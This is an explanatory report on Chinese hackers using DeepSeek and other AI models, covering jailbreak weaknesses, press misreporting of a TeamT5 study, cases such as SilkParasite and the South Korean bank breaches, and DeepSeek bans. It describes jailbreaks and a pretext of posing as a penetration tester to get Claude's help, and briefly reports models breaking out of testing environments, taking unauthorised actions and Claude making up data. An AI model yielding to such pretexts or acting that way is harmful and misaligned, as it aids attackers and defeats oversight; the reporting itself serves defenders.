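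Newer American models can also be jailbroken. Britain's AI Security Institute found what it called universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the trade site Forkast. These allowed long tasks in finding software flaws and writing exploits. The internet-security blog Educated Guesswork calls the guardrails on hosted models "modestly effective", which seems about right for a skilled attacker.

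The number of public cases is a bad measure of which models hackers use most, because it overstates the abuse of American models relative to DeepSeek. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can see what their customers do, and they publish some of what they find. Nobody can do that for a downloaded copy of DeepSeek. Its use comes to light only when hackers leave their own files exposed, as in Zhuhai, or when investigators recover those files, as TeamT5 did.

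### How large is the gap?

There is little or no gap between DeepSeek's safeguards and American ones when a request is crude and undisguised, since V4 Pro refused every such request FAR.AI sent it. The gap appears when users try to disguise what they want, and it was 86 percentage points on CAISI's 2025 test. It is probably smaller now because DeepSeek has improved its model, but a model that loses 40 to 65 points under attack is still easy to misuse. The weakness comes partly from DeepSeek's training and partly from missing or ineffective filters.

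The difference in supervision may matter more to a state-affiliated group than the difference in refusals. Such a group can spend an afternoon on a jailbreak. Working through an American company's servers is a greater risk, because it leaves a record of the group's targets and methods that the company can study, publish or give to the authorities. DeepSeek's hosted service keeps any such record in China, and a downloaded copy leaves none outside the group's own machines. That would remain true of downloaded copies even if Chinese models were better trained and DeepSeek filtered its servers more strictly.

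Hackers may also choose DeepSeek for its price. In its spring evaluation, CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to run than the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks. A group that cared only about its budget might well have picked DeepSeek, so its popularity among hackers is not by itself evidence that its safeguards are weak.

Under a policy that DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026, a model cleared for its online service will need separate approval before the company releases it for download, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The policy can't affect copies of V4 Pro that people have already downloaded.

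## How did the press present the study?

Most outlets correctly reported that Chinese hackers are using cheap AI to attack more often and that many of them choose DeepSeek. But some headlines presented DeepSeek as the cause of the increase, and several articles, including one from the Argentine news site Infobae, mixed TeamT5's finding with Unit 42's report on the operator in Zhuhai. The Infobae article also described a test of American models that never took place.

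### How the story spread

Bloomberg published its story on 24 August. Infobae's unsigned Spanish version, *Hackers chinos duplicaron sus ciberataques tras integrar DeepSeek en sus operaciones* (2026), followed within hours, just after midnight UTC. The Indian outlets NDTV and Deccan Chronicle ran Bloomberg's text. ThreatCluster's *Chinese Hackers Leverage DeepSeek AI for Increased Cyberattacks* (2026), a summary on a site that collects security news, lists several more outlets, including the Straits Times in Singapore and Yahoo Finance in Britain. By the end of 25 August the story had also appeared in German, Japanese and Thai.

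Everything these outlets reported about TeamT5 goes back to one Bloomberg article, so they don't corroborate one another. Even the small discrepancies between them probably come from Bloomberg. Infobae reported that OpenAI did not reply to the reporters, while NDTV's copy includes a statement from an OpenAI spokesperson, probably because Infobae worked from an early version of the story.

Some outlets ran only part of another outlet's article. OODA Loop's security brief, *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*, reprinted Bloomberg's opening, including the caveat that researchers could not always identify the model. CINA Radio, a Bollywood music station, ran only NDTV's sentence about the doubling.

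### The headlines

The reprints had restrained headlines. Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) left the doubling to a subheading.

Elsewhere, the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) led with DeepSeek's popularity among hackers, as did Miranda (2026) in *Esta IA es la favorita de los hackers para realizar ciberataques*, on the Spanish technology site Hipertextual. BigGo ファイナンス's Japanese summary, *中国系国家ハッカー、DeepSeek AI活用で攻撃量が倍増＝研究者* (2026), led with the doubling in attack volume, as did *DeepSeek enciende las alarmas* (2026), from the Peruvian broadcaster Panamericana Televisión, and *CVE-2026-33017 in KI-gestützte Angriffe* (2026), a blog post by the German IT company ctsd.

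| Outlet or author | Headline in English, some shortened | Credits researchers? |
|---|---|---|
| NDTV | Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say | Yes |
| Deccan Chronicle | China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say | Yes |
| BigGo ファイナンス | Chinese state hackers' attacks double with DeepSeek AI, researchers say | Yes |
| RYT9 | DeepSeek becomes Chinese hackers' favourite AI: cheap, with few restrictions | No |
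| Miranda | This AI is hackers' favourite for cyberattacks (and it isn't Claude) | No |
| Infobae | Chinese hackers doubled their cyberattacks after integrating DeepSeek | No |
| Panamericana Televisión | DeepSeek sets off alarms: China-linked hackers double cyberattacks using AI | No |
| ctsd | DeepSeek doubles China's "hacktivity" | No |

Infobae's "after", like Bloomberg's "since", gives only the order of events. ctsd's headline attributes the doubling to DeepSeek, although the summary beneath it also lists ChatGPT and Claude Code. The headline begins with the identifying number of the Langflow flaw from the Zhuhai case, which has no known connection to TeamT5's groups.

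Only Miranda's headline names an American model, and only to rule it out. Yet he reports in the article that the group Slime22 used Claude Code. He also misreports the trick, writing that the hackers added Claude Code to pose as an engineer when, according to Bloomberg, they posed as one to get Claude's help.

ChatGPT appears in none of these headlines, though Bloomberg's reporters had seen evidence of its use. The screenshots that CyCraft described showed hackers asking ChatGPT to help build a module to decrypt their copy of a think-tank employee's database from Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The start-up that the screenshots came from charged 300,000 to 500,000 yuan ($44,500 to $74,000) for its software. One customer's activity overlapped with that of Mustang Panda, a group that the US Justice Department considers state-backed. An editor could fairly have led with this case, but it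 would have complicated a story about Chinese hackers and Chinese AI.

### A gap that worries the West

About 12 hours after its first article, Infobae published a longer and more alarming one, *DeepSeek y los hackers de Xi Jinping*, by Pérez Izquierdo (2026), the director of its Latin American edition. The headline describes doubled attacks, almost no controls and "una brecha que inquieta a Occidente" (a gap that worries the West). The illustration shows an octopus with DeepSeek's logo, along with Xi and the US Capitol.

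The gap Pérez Izquierdo describes is a difference between the safeguards of Western laboratories and those of Chinese developers, not a difference in hacking skill or in the power of AI models.

The worry he documents comes from security companies. He quotes Taiwan's TeamT5 and the American company Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against attacks like these. Both know the subject well, but neither speaks for Western governments.

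According to NDTV's copy of the Bloomberg report, US national security officials were anxious about advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had broken out of testing environments. The subheading of Infobae's first article broadened this to concern in Washington about offensive AI in general. Less than a day after Bloomberg's report, Sriram (2026) applied the concern to DeepSeek, writing in *Hackers are using China’s Deepseek AI model to increase cyberattacks* that its growing use was "obviously going to raise the alarm bells" among US security officials, but cited nobody.

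Western readers have some reason for concern. According to SC Media, hackers used both DeepSeek and Claude Code in a campaign against financial firms in Europe and Australia, which Hunt.io uncovered in June. But in Bloomberg's new cases, the think tank is the only target described as Western, and the model involved there was American.

### Checking Infobae's claims

The most serious error is Pérez Izquierdo's claim that the American models Claude and Codex refused similar offensive tasks when tested "bajo los mismos parámetros" (under the same parameters), while DeepSeek carried out the attacks as requested. Unit 42 examined files that one hacker had left exposed and ran no such test. In those files, the hacker used Claude Code only for setup and connection checks. There is no record of the hacker asking Claude to attack anything, and therefore no record of a refusal.

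The claim about Codex is better supported, because OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules. But the hacker used Codex and DeepSeek under different conditions, reaching Codex through a proxy, an intermediary server that hides where requests come from, and DeepSeek through a program that came with a jailbreaking tool. Codex may also have helped with some of the hacker's exploits.

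The error may have started with the word "testing". Unit 42 wrote of the hacker's "limited usage and testing of Western platforms", meaning that the hacker was trying them out, but a hurried reader could think the researchers had run an experiment. Unit 42 also wrote that Western controls "likely" limited the models' usefulness to the hacker, and other retellings left out "likely". CybersecAsia reported that safety measures had blocked malicious requests to both Claude Code and OpenAI's models. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-generated incident entry dated 30 July, had already described Western platforms as refusing offensive tasks.

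Pérez Izquierdo also calls DeepSeek's safeguards "prácticamente inexistentes" (practically non-existent). Charles Li of TeamT5 had called them "very low", and Unit 42 "minimal". The difference matters because DeepSeek V4 Pro refuses nearly all plainly malicious requests. Pérez Izquierdo adds that DeepSeek's low cost is subsidised. Bloomberg's story mentions the low cost but no subsidy.

Pérez Izquierdo describes campaigns that once took months and now take minutes. Unit 42's closest statement is that the agent did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes". Hundreds of hours can amount to months of work, but choosing targets is only one part of a campaign, and this agent failed to break into any of the targets it chose. Unit 42's figure also seems generous, because an ordinary script could have probed the same addresses just as quickly. Pérez Izquierdo attributes a longer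 version of the statement to Palo Alto Networks, with a warning about large-scale risks to companies. That warning isn't in Unit 42's report, though it may come from elsewhere in the company.

Pérez Izquierdo also presents Unit 42 as backing TeamT5's report. But Unit 42's earlier report was about a single opportunist and counted no attacks by state-affiliated groups, so it could not support the claim that such attacks had doubled. He describes this opportunist as a hacker who used the Beijing regime's preferred tool, though Li had said only that DeepSeek was the choice of Chinese hackers.

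The same day, the Bolivian news site eju.tv reprinted the article as *DeepSeek y los hackers de Xi Jinping* (2026), with credit to Infobae. The reprint repeated the errors, including the supposed test.

### The sceptical versions

Outlets that played down the threat also mixed up the two reports. In *Hackers chinos duplicaron sus ataques al sumar IA barata a sus operaciones*, Fabbretti (2026) wrote for Gizmodo's Spanish edition that autonomous AI had breached nothing in the best-documented case. Her account of Unit 42's findings is accurate, and was useful on a day of alarming headlines. But she presents the case as one of the most cited findings in TeamT5's report. She says that the report's small print tells a more nuanced story, but the details she cites come from Unit 42's report, which is about a different hacker.

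The summary above Fabbretti's article describes 25,209 vulnerable systems, but Unit 42 gave that number for all copies of n8n exposed to the internet in China, whether or not they were vulnerable. Fabbretti also describes the work of Grimfengxi, Huapi and Teleboyi as reconnaissance and preparation, though Huapi had used its model to attack a company's email system.

Miranda distinguishes between the two reports but overgeneralizes from the Zhuhai case, concluding that hackers still can't use AI to automate attacks. The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is a strong counterexample. Fabbretti notes that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of it, though Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made up data.

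### Specialist outlets

In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, described DeepSeek's safeguards as "relatively low" and explained that the model is therefore less likely to refuse malicious requests. It also mentioned the hackers' use of Claude Code and ChatGPT, and noted that officials had not said whether AI was involved in recent attacks on US government bodies.

The newsletter was less careful about cause. It says the hackers are "now able" to launch more than twice as many attacks, which implies that AI made the increase possible, although the figure is only a before-and-after count. It also omits the caveat about identifying models. The item appears under a heading about critical infrastructure, alongside suspected Iranian attacks on water systems and a power plant. A reader could easily conclude that Chinese attacks on infrastructure had doubled, but TeamT5's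 published cases do not involve infrastructure.

The OECD's incident monitor correctly filed TeamT5's finding and the Zhuhai case as separate entries, but the AI-generated text of both contains errors. The TeamT5 entry includes "independent hackers" among the groups that doubled their attacks, although Bloomberg's story does not mention them. The Zhuhai entry credits the AI with compromising systems, when every confirmed success was manual.

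In *DeepSeek Is a Win for Chinese Hackers*, Uren (2025) predicted that DeepSeek's models would give Chinese cyber spies a home-grown capability. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, published the article in February 2025, 18 months before the study. TeamT5's scripts and logs are evidence that he was right.

### Which caveats survived?

| Caveat | Kept by | Lost by |
|---|---|---|
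| Researchers could not always identify the model | Infobae's first article, Fabbretti, RYT9, OODA Loop | Center for AI Safety, Sriram |
| Huapi's model was only probably DeepSeek | Infobae's first article, Fabbretti | Miranda, ThreatCluster |
| Hackers also used American models | Infobae's first article, Fabbretti, Miranda, BigGo ファイナンス, Center for AI Safety | Sriram |
| The Zhuhai operator was a separate case | Miranda, BigGo ファイナンス | Pérez Izquierdo, Fabbretti, ctsd |

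Infobae's first article reported the study well because it stayed close to Bloomberg's text. Most errors occurred when writers added the Zhuhai case for detail or shortened a sentence that contained "likely". The most important omission was in Bloomberg's own story, which gave no starting count for the doubling, so outlets that relied on it had none to report.

Even so, most of these articles gave readers a roughly correct picture. Bloomberg's central point was that experienced hackers can do more with a cheap model well behind the best. RYT9 made the same point in its opening paragraph, and the Center for AI Safety treated it as the main lesson. Hunt.io's evidence from the hackers' servers independently supports the claim that Chinese hackers use DeepSeek.

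Pérez Izquierdo was also right about the gap. Eleven months earlier, the US agency CAISI had published the kind of comparison he describes, and DeepSeek's models did far worse in it than the American ones.

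## How serious is the threat, according to security firms and cyber agencies?

Security firms and cyber agencies broadly agree that AI has made hacking cheaper and faster, but they disagree about how much else has changed. Some analysts think AI changes the contest between hackers and defenders, because a small team can attack more targets, rewrite its malware faster and hide its identity better. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) stresses that hackers are still exploiting old weaknesses, and that ordinary security practice would stop nearly everything it has seen. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the first is based largely on cases of careful spying and the second on noisy, automated attacks.

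### SilkParasite

Five days before the TeamT5 story, the security company Bitdefender published its findings on an espionage operation against Central Asian governments. According to *SilkParasite* (Zugec, 2026), the investigation began with one suspicious infection, around October 2025, at a government body involved in economic decisions. Over months of work, Bitdefender found seven families of remote access tools, malware that lets an intruder control a machine from afar, and five of them were new to researchers.

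The hackers sent officials Office documents containing malicious code, sometimes posing as ministries. Their main tool, DriveSilkRAT, received commands through a shared Google Drive folder, so its traffic looked like ordinary office work. Most of the tools began with few functions and downloaded others only when the hackers needed them, so a defender who found one component could easily miss the rest. Bitdefender counted about 65 infections but treats that as an upper limit because the same machine could be counted more than once.

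The signs of AI in the code are modest. Two of the tools had encryption keys that looked like placeholders, such as "change_this_key". One of those two also contained test code that developers normally remove before release, and it shared a design with another tool written in a different programming language, as if someone had asked a model to build the same thing twice. Human programmers leave such traces too, and Bitdefender has only medium confidence that the developers used AI. It is more confident that the hackers used AI to make the bait, which included a clearly AI-generated fake website for regional energy cooperation. None of these traces shows which model was used, so the case is not evidence about DeepSeek.

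Bitdefender also has only medium confidence in the Chinese link. Cisco Talos had earlier tied one of the seven tools to a China-based group, some of the internet addresses belonged to a Chinese telecoms network, and the targets fit Chinese interests. But Chinese groups share tools, so Bitdefender declined to name a specific group. Malpedia's *SilkParasite* likewise records a cluster of activity, not an established group. The Record's *China’s ‘SilkParasite’ espionage operation targeting Central Asia with AI-assisted malware* goes further and attributes the campaign to "military-grade hackers based in China", though with an "allegedly".

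Zugec concludes that malware of this quality "remains firmly the work of human professionals", who used AI to move faster. By contrast, he writes, the largely AI-generated malware of another group, APT36, tended to fail when the logic got difficult.

Uren draws a more worrying conclusion from the same evidence. He calls SilkParasite the first compelling example he has seen of a competent espionage group working AI into its routine. Its operators kept control and used AI to do more of the disciplined work they already did. In the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, by contrast, the hackers let Claude do the hacking, and the results were noisy and full of errors. In the past, publishing a group's tools set it back significantly, but Uren expects SilkParasite to return fairly quickly.

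That would be a significant change, because exposure is one of the few ways defenders can set back foreign spies. But it is still a prediction. SilkParasite was skilled enough to write seven tools in four languages, and Bitdefender can't measure how much longer the work would have taken without AI.

### More work from the same hackers

TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) has more direct evidence of AI use. Earth Krahang, a Chinese-aligned group, used AI to improve a published exploit for a WordPress plugin so that it could scan for vulnerable websites automatically and at scale. Another group, Earth Naga, developed a malicious script by prompting a model repeatedly. TrendAI found several versions of the script on a server, with the model's replies still in the code as comments.

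In Thailand, hackers gave Claude Code much more independence. They told the model the job was a penetration test (an authorised break-in), much the same lie Slime22 had used. The agent then scanned the victim's internal network, collected passwords and tried several exploits, including EternalBlue, which attacks a Windows flaw that Microsoft patched in 2017. An agent can keep working through a long list of old exploits until it finds a machine that nobody has updated.

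Only three of the nine examples in the chapter on Chinese campaigns in TrendAI's report involve AI. In the others, hackers hid commands in unsent email drafts, spent weeks winning a victim's trust by email, or disabled security software through a flawed driver. Some of these are at least as sophisticated as the AI cases. In the chapter, TrendAI names Claude Code and Trae, a programming tool from TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, but not DeepSeek.

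Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, cites the boldest example, an almost autonomous attack on Taiwan's government in early July described by the Israeli firm Dream. Over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. They then targeted the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that an AI agent had broken into government systems, but named no culprit and reported no disruption.

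This is stronger evidence than SilkParasite that the contest has changed, because the agents did much of the intrusion themselves and got results. But it reveals little about DeepSeek, because Dream could not determine which model the hackers used.

### Does AI hide the attacker?

AI can make attacks harder to attribute by letting hackers vary their tools quickly. If a group can have a tool rewritten in another programming language in an afternoon, two of its attacks may share no code. SilkParasite's operators also changed their encryption keys, server addresses and file names between versions.

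Bitdefender still connected all seven tools, though they looked different, because the hackers had used DriveSilkRAT to install the other six. Rewriting code doesn't remove this kind of link. Bitdefender could not name the group, which it blames on Chinese hackers sharing tools, a practice that long predates AI.

Free attack programs make this sharing worse. When spies and criminals both download the same agent, investigators who find it on a victim's network learn very little about who put it there.

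Lee is more concerned with who can see what attackers are doing. He thinks the TeamT5 story matters more than the attack on Taiwan's government because it shows hackers moving to models whose developers, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, don't report abuse.

Lee contrasts this with QScan, a scanning system that a Chinese contractor built the old way. Its machines received commands from a few central web domains, which the US Justice Department seized on 26 August. If a group runs an open-weight model on its own machines, governments have no similar central point they can seize to cut off the model, though they can still seize the servers the group uses for attacks.

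AI can also expose the people who use it. Earth Krahang's improved exploit contained comments in Simplified Chinese, which hinted at the author's origin. Agents also log what their users asked for and what happened next. The operator in Zhuhai left a whole workspace open to the internet, and the hacker behind this autumn's attacks on South Korean banks made a similar mistake. For now, AI probably makes careless groups easier to identify, though it helps careful ones avoid identification.

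### The South Korean banks

The break-ins at South Korean financial institutions came to light on 30 September 2026. A week later, the known toll was at least seven institutions and 68,000 people, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). Other counts differ because they measure different things. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026) reports at least five affected lenders, while *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports at least nine targeted banks.

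About 25,000 Shinhan Bank customers were affected, compared with 119 at KB Kookmin Bank and 89 at Hana Bank, the other two large banks that disclosed figures, according to Lee Hyo-jin's *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026). If these figures and the total of 68,000 use the same definition, more than 40,000 of the victims were customers of other institutions. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, incomes, borrowing histories and loan limits. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), a summary of reporting by the security site BleepingComputer, also lists exposed credit card information and some system outages.

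The hacker used Artex, the same Chinese tool that CrowdStrike found in the Vapor Panda espionage campaign. 정 (2026) explains in *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구* that Artex is an agent that calls on whichever AI models the user connects, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer, developed it so that organisations could look for weaknesses in their own networks. In September it won a Chinese competition for AI agents that attack and defend computer systems.

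CrowdStrike found the hacker's server, which had folders open to anyone. Files there showed that Artex ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The hacker probably bought access to the model through a reseller, which would have made it harder for DeepSeek to spot them. This is unusually good evidence that DeepSeek played a part in a damaging attack, because it comes from the tool's configuration.

Claude's role is less clear. Coker (2026) reports in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* that Claude helped with the theft. The hacker used Claude Code, but that program can run on other companies' models. CrowdStrike found that some sessions used GLM-5.3, from China's Zhipu AI, and Grok 4.6, from Elon Musk's xAI. Bot Mutiny notes that the report does not identify the model used in the other sessions.

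Nobody has publicly identified the hacker. CrowdStrike believes the person speaks Chinese and pointed to a possible suspect, a 26-year-old based in China. South Korean police were considering both an individual and an organised group, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The motive is also uncertain. CrowdStrike described the hacker as financially motivated, but the recovered files showed no specific plan for making money.

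CrowdStrike's description fits a criminal better than a spy, so the case doesn't support TeamT5's claim about state-affiliated groups. It does show what a DeepSeek model can add to a capable attack tool.

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said AI now lets people hack easily "even without specialized skills". That is partly right, because Artex packages a professional's methods, so its users need less skill than its author did. But it isn't clear from the public accounts how much this hacker already knew. Smalley's description of the breaches as the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector is also doubtful, since in June Hunt.io found hackers using DeepSeek and Claude Code against financial firms in Europe and Australia.

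### Old weaknesses, faster attacks

The clearest statement of the calmer view is *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a blog post published in November by the NCSC, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ. Three NCSC specialists wrote it, including David Chismon, the chief technology officer for architecture. The post reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, across several sectors. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, adds that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the hackers a foothold for further work.

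The attackers were using agents that security professionals had designed for testing. Artex was getting the most attention, and the NCSC named five others. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) quotes the NCSC as attributing the low cost of these attacks to the agents themselves, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". That matches what CrowdStrike found in South Korea. It also fits TeamT5's explanation of why hackers like DeepSeek, although Martin's account of the NCSC's post doesn't mention a specific model.

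According to the NCSC, these agents are faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and learn from failure immediately. But they exploit no new kinds of weakness, and they run hacking tools that a typical attacker could already get. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect. The NCSC concluded that good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

The NCSC is describing only the attacks it has seen. A national agency hears about attacks that victims notice, and victims notice noisy attacks most. SilkParasite operated for most of a year, and its hackers designed their tools to go unnoticed. A few intrusions like that could do more damage than hundreds of clumsy ones without changing the NCSC's impression much. The agency cautions that future attack programs may be quieter.

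On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports his reasoning that AI lets people discover long-tolerated flaws at great scale. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise, without giving a figure. That rise involved old weaknesses, so the increase in attacks on newly found flaws that Horne feared may still be to come.

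Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature. At the start of December, the NCSC's post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) went further, arguing that the progress of the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

The NCSC says most victims could have avoided the attacks it has seen so far, but it does not think the threat is small. Its *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks but do little to change what hackers want. In its earlier forecast of the threat up to 2027, which has held up well, the NCSC judged that most hacking groups would almost certainly use or adapt commercial and open-source models instead of building their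 own.

### What official warnings say about DeepSeek

Official warnings from this period seldom mention DeepSeek, and the three issued closest in date to the TeamT5 story do not mention TeamT5.

The FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber National Mission Force issued a joint advisory, *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), on 26 August, two days after Bloomberg's report. It is about the group behind QScan, a group the agencies trace to a company in Nanjing that does business with China's Ministry of State Security. In the only sentence about AI in the 36-page advisory, the agencies write that the group has been "heavily researching and integrating AI" into its work over the last two years. They don't specify which models the group used or what it gained from them. The NSA (2026) press release on the advisory does not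 mention AI.

The advisory appears to come from an investigation separate from TeamT5's and much longer, even though the timing might suggest a response to the TeamT5 finding. It covers activity going back to 2018 and lists hundreds of internet addresses.

According to the advisory, QScan processed more than two million scanning and testing tasks on one day in 2024, with a library of over 200 exploits. Teleboyi, by comparison, gathered about 1,000 addresses with DeepSeek. A model adds to conventional scanning by choosing among the results and adapting the next step, which used to take a person's time.

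More scanning doesn't guarantee more break-ins. In May 2024 the group took data from over 300 organisations using one flaw in a security product. But the agencies' sample of its activity also includes failed attempts on the US Senate, a hospital system and an election system in 2026, after it had supposedly been using AI for about two years.

CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the European Union's institutions, does mention DeepSeek in its September brief. *Cyber Brief (August 2026)* (2026) draws on 385 public reports and includes one short item on the Zhuhai operator. Like CybersecAsia, it counts all 460 targets as part of the AI campaign. It adds that its conclusions reflect only what public sources report. Its summary of the month's AI news led with models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI that had taken unauthorised actions during tests, rather than with hackers who use AI.

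Warnings have since become more specific about tools. According to Martin, Artex was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

Knowing the name of the attack program is often more useful to network defenders than knowing which AI model it uses, because victims usually can't see the model. Artex leaves traces that defenders can look for. In South Korea, investigators found the Chinese title of its control panel on some of the servers used in the attacks.

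### What defenders can do

Bitdefender, TrendAI and CrowdStrike all sell protection against the attacks they describe, so they have a reason to make the threat sound serious. TrendAI's report directs readers to its paid platform for the full research. Bitdefender, however, was careful not to exaggerate AI's role in SilkParasite. Government agencies, which have nothing to sell, recommend steps that address most of the weaknesses the firms describe.

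Quick updates matter most against automated attacks. The QTFY advisory recommends automatic updates wherever possible and planning to replace devices that their makers no longer support. TrendAI describes a group that kept exploiting a flaw in the file-compression program WinRAR for months, because the program doesn't update itself. CERT-EU reports that hackers were already trying to exploit a critical flaw in SAP's online-shop software three days after the company fixed it.

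The American agencies also advise organisations to check regularly for passwords, access keys and configuration details they have exposed on the internet by mistake. The NCSC warns that an AI agent can find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

Updates don't help against a zero-day, a flaw that hackers exploit before a fix exists. QTFY used zero-days against three US Department of Energy laboratories in September 2024. The advisory therefore recommends separating critical systems from edge devices, the routers and gateways that connect a network to the internet, so that breaking into one device doesn't give hackers access to everything else.

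The agencies also tell defenders to search their networks for known signs of the hackers, such as particular files and addresses. This works best against groups that reuse their tools. SilkParasite's operators hid almost every malware tool behind a different legitimate program, and Bitdefender warns that a rule written to catch one would miss the others. Against such a group, defenders need to watch for suspicious behaviour as well as known files.

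South Korean banks must keep their internal networks separate from the internet, which makes it difficult for them to use AI-based defences that run online. After the breaches, financial authorities began to consider relaxing the rule. That would give the banks better tools for spotting automated attacks but weaken the kind of separation that the American agencies recommend.

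## Did the study lead governments to ban DeepSeek from their systems?

No, several governments banned DeepSeek from their systems in 2025, and the main American order is dated a month before Bloomberg published TeamT5's finding. The officials behind these bans worried mostly about DeepSeek users' data. TeamT5 studied people who use DeepSeek to attack others, and stopping public bodies from buying or using it does very little about them.

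### The bans of 2025

The first bans came within weeks of DeepSeek's rise to fame in late January 2025. Taiwan and Australia barred it from government systems in early February, and the Czech government followed in July. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. In South Korea, the foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025 because of its data collection and the risk of leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

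American states moved just as fast. Inside Government Contracts' *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes executive action in Texas, New York and Virginia, and bills in Georgia and Kansas that would also have covered other Chinese models. The Virginia governor's order, *Banning the Use of DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence on State Government Technology* (2025), covers every device the state owns or leases and every network it owns or maintains.

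Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* dates the order to 11 February 2025, 18 months before the study. The governor feared that the Chinese government could get hold of users' data. He also distrusted the product because studies had found security flaws, including unencrypted transmission and vulnerability to jailbreaks. TeamT5 later gave weak resistance to jailbreaks as part of its explanation for DeepSeek's popularity with hackers.

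In December 2025, through the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress required the director of national intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, to write standards for removing DeepSeek from those agencies' national security systems, including systems that contractors run for them. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the text under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. The first version of the standards was due within 60 days of the act becoming law. The standards must allow exceptions for national security purposes and for research, with rules to limit the risk in each case.

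Section 6604 covers "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" but doesn't mention model weights or other companies' products. It might not apply to a contractor who runs a downloaded copy of the model inside a different program on one of these systems.

### The order of 24 July

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued a broader ban for civilian agencies. Its Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 requires them to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they already have. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the order at length. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, signed off on the order, which lists 24 July 2026 as its original release date. The order became public only on 19 October, when DHS filed a notice for the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, which printed the notice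 the next day.

The order removing DeepSeek from federal civilian IT systems dates from July, before TeamT5's finding came out in August. Readers who saw the finding and then learned of the ban in October could easily have assumed that one led to the other. Some coverage made the timing clear, including Nagle's article for the law and policy site Just Security, headlined *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026).

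The dates rule out Bloomberg's story as the cause of the order. It's still possible that TeamT5 prompted it, since the company has American clients and could have shared its findings privately before August. However, the risks that DHS lists concern agencies' own use of DeepSeek, and Bot Mutiny's account of them includes nothing about hackers using the model.

The order's legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains the procedure. The Federal Acquisition Security Council takes referrals about risky suppliers from inside and outside government. It reviews public and non-public information and recommends whether to exclude a supplier or remove its products. DHS can then issue an order for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for defence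 agencies, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies.

The first order under the act came only in 2025, seven years after Congress passed it. *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, a guide for contractors by the law firm PilieroMazza, describes an order that the intelligence director's office issued against Acronis, a Swiss-based cybersecurity company. A standard clause in federal contracts bars contractors from supplying products banned under these orders or using them to carry out the contract.

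### Why DHS wanted DeepSeek out

DHS is mainly concerned with where users' data goes. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives government cyber and intelligence services wide access to private companies' infrastructure. DeepSeek's own service collects personal information when people open an account and may track them afterwards. An employee who pastes a document into a prompt may be sending it to China. DHS also warns that the models could contain malware or other vulnerabilities, and that DeepSeek's iPhone app has several critical flaws.

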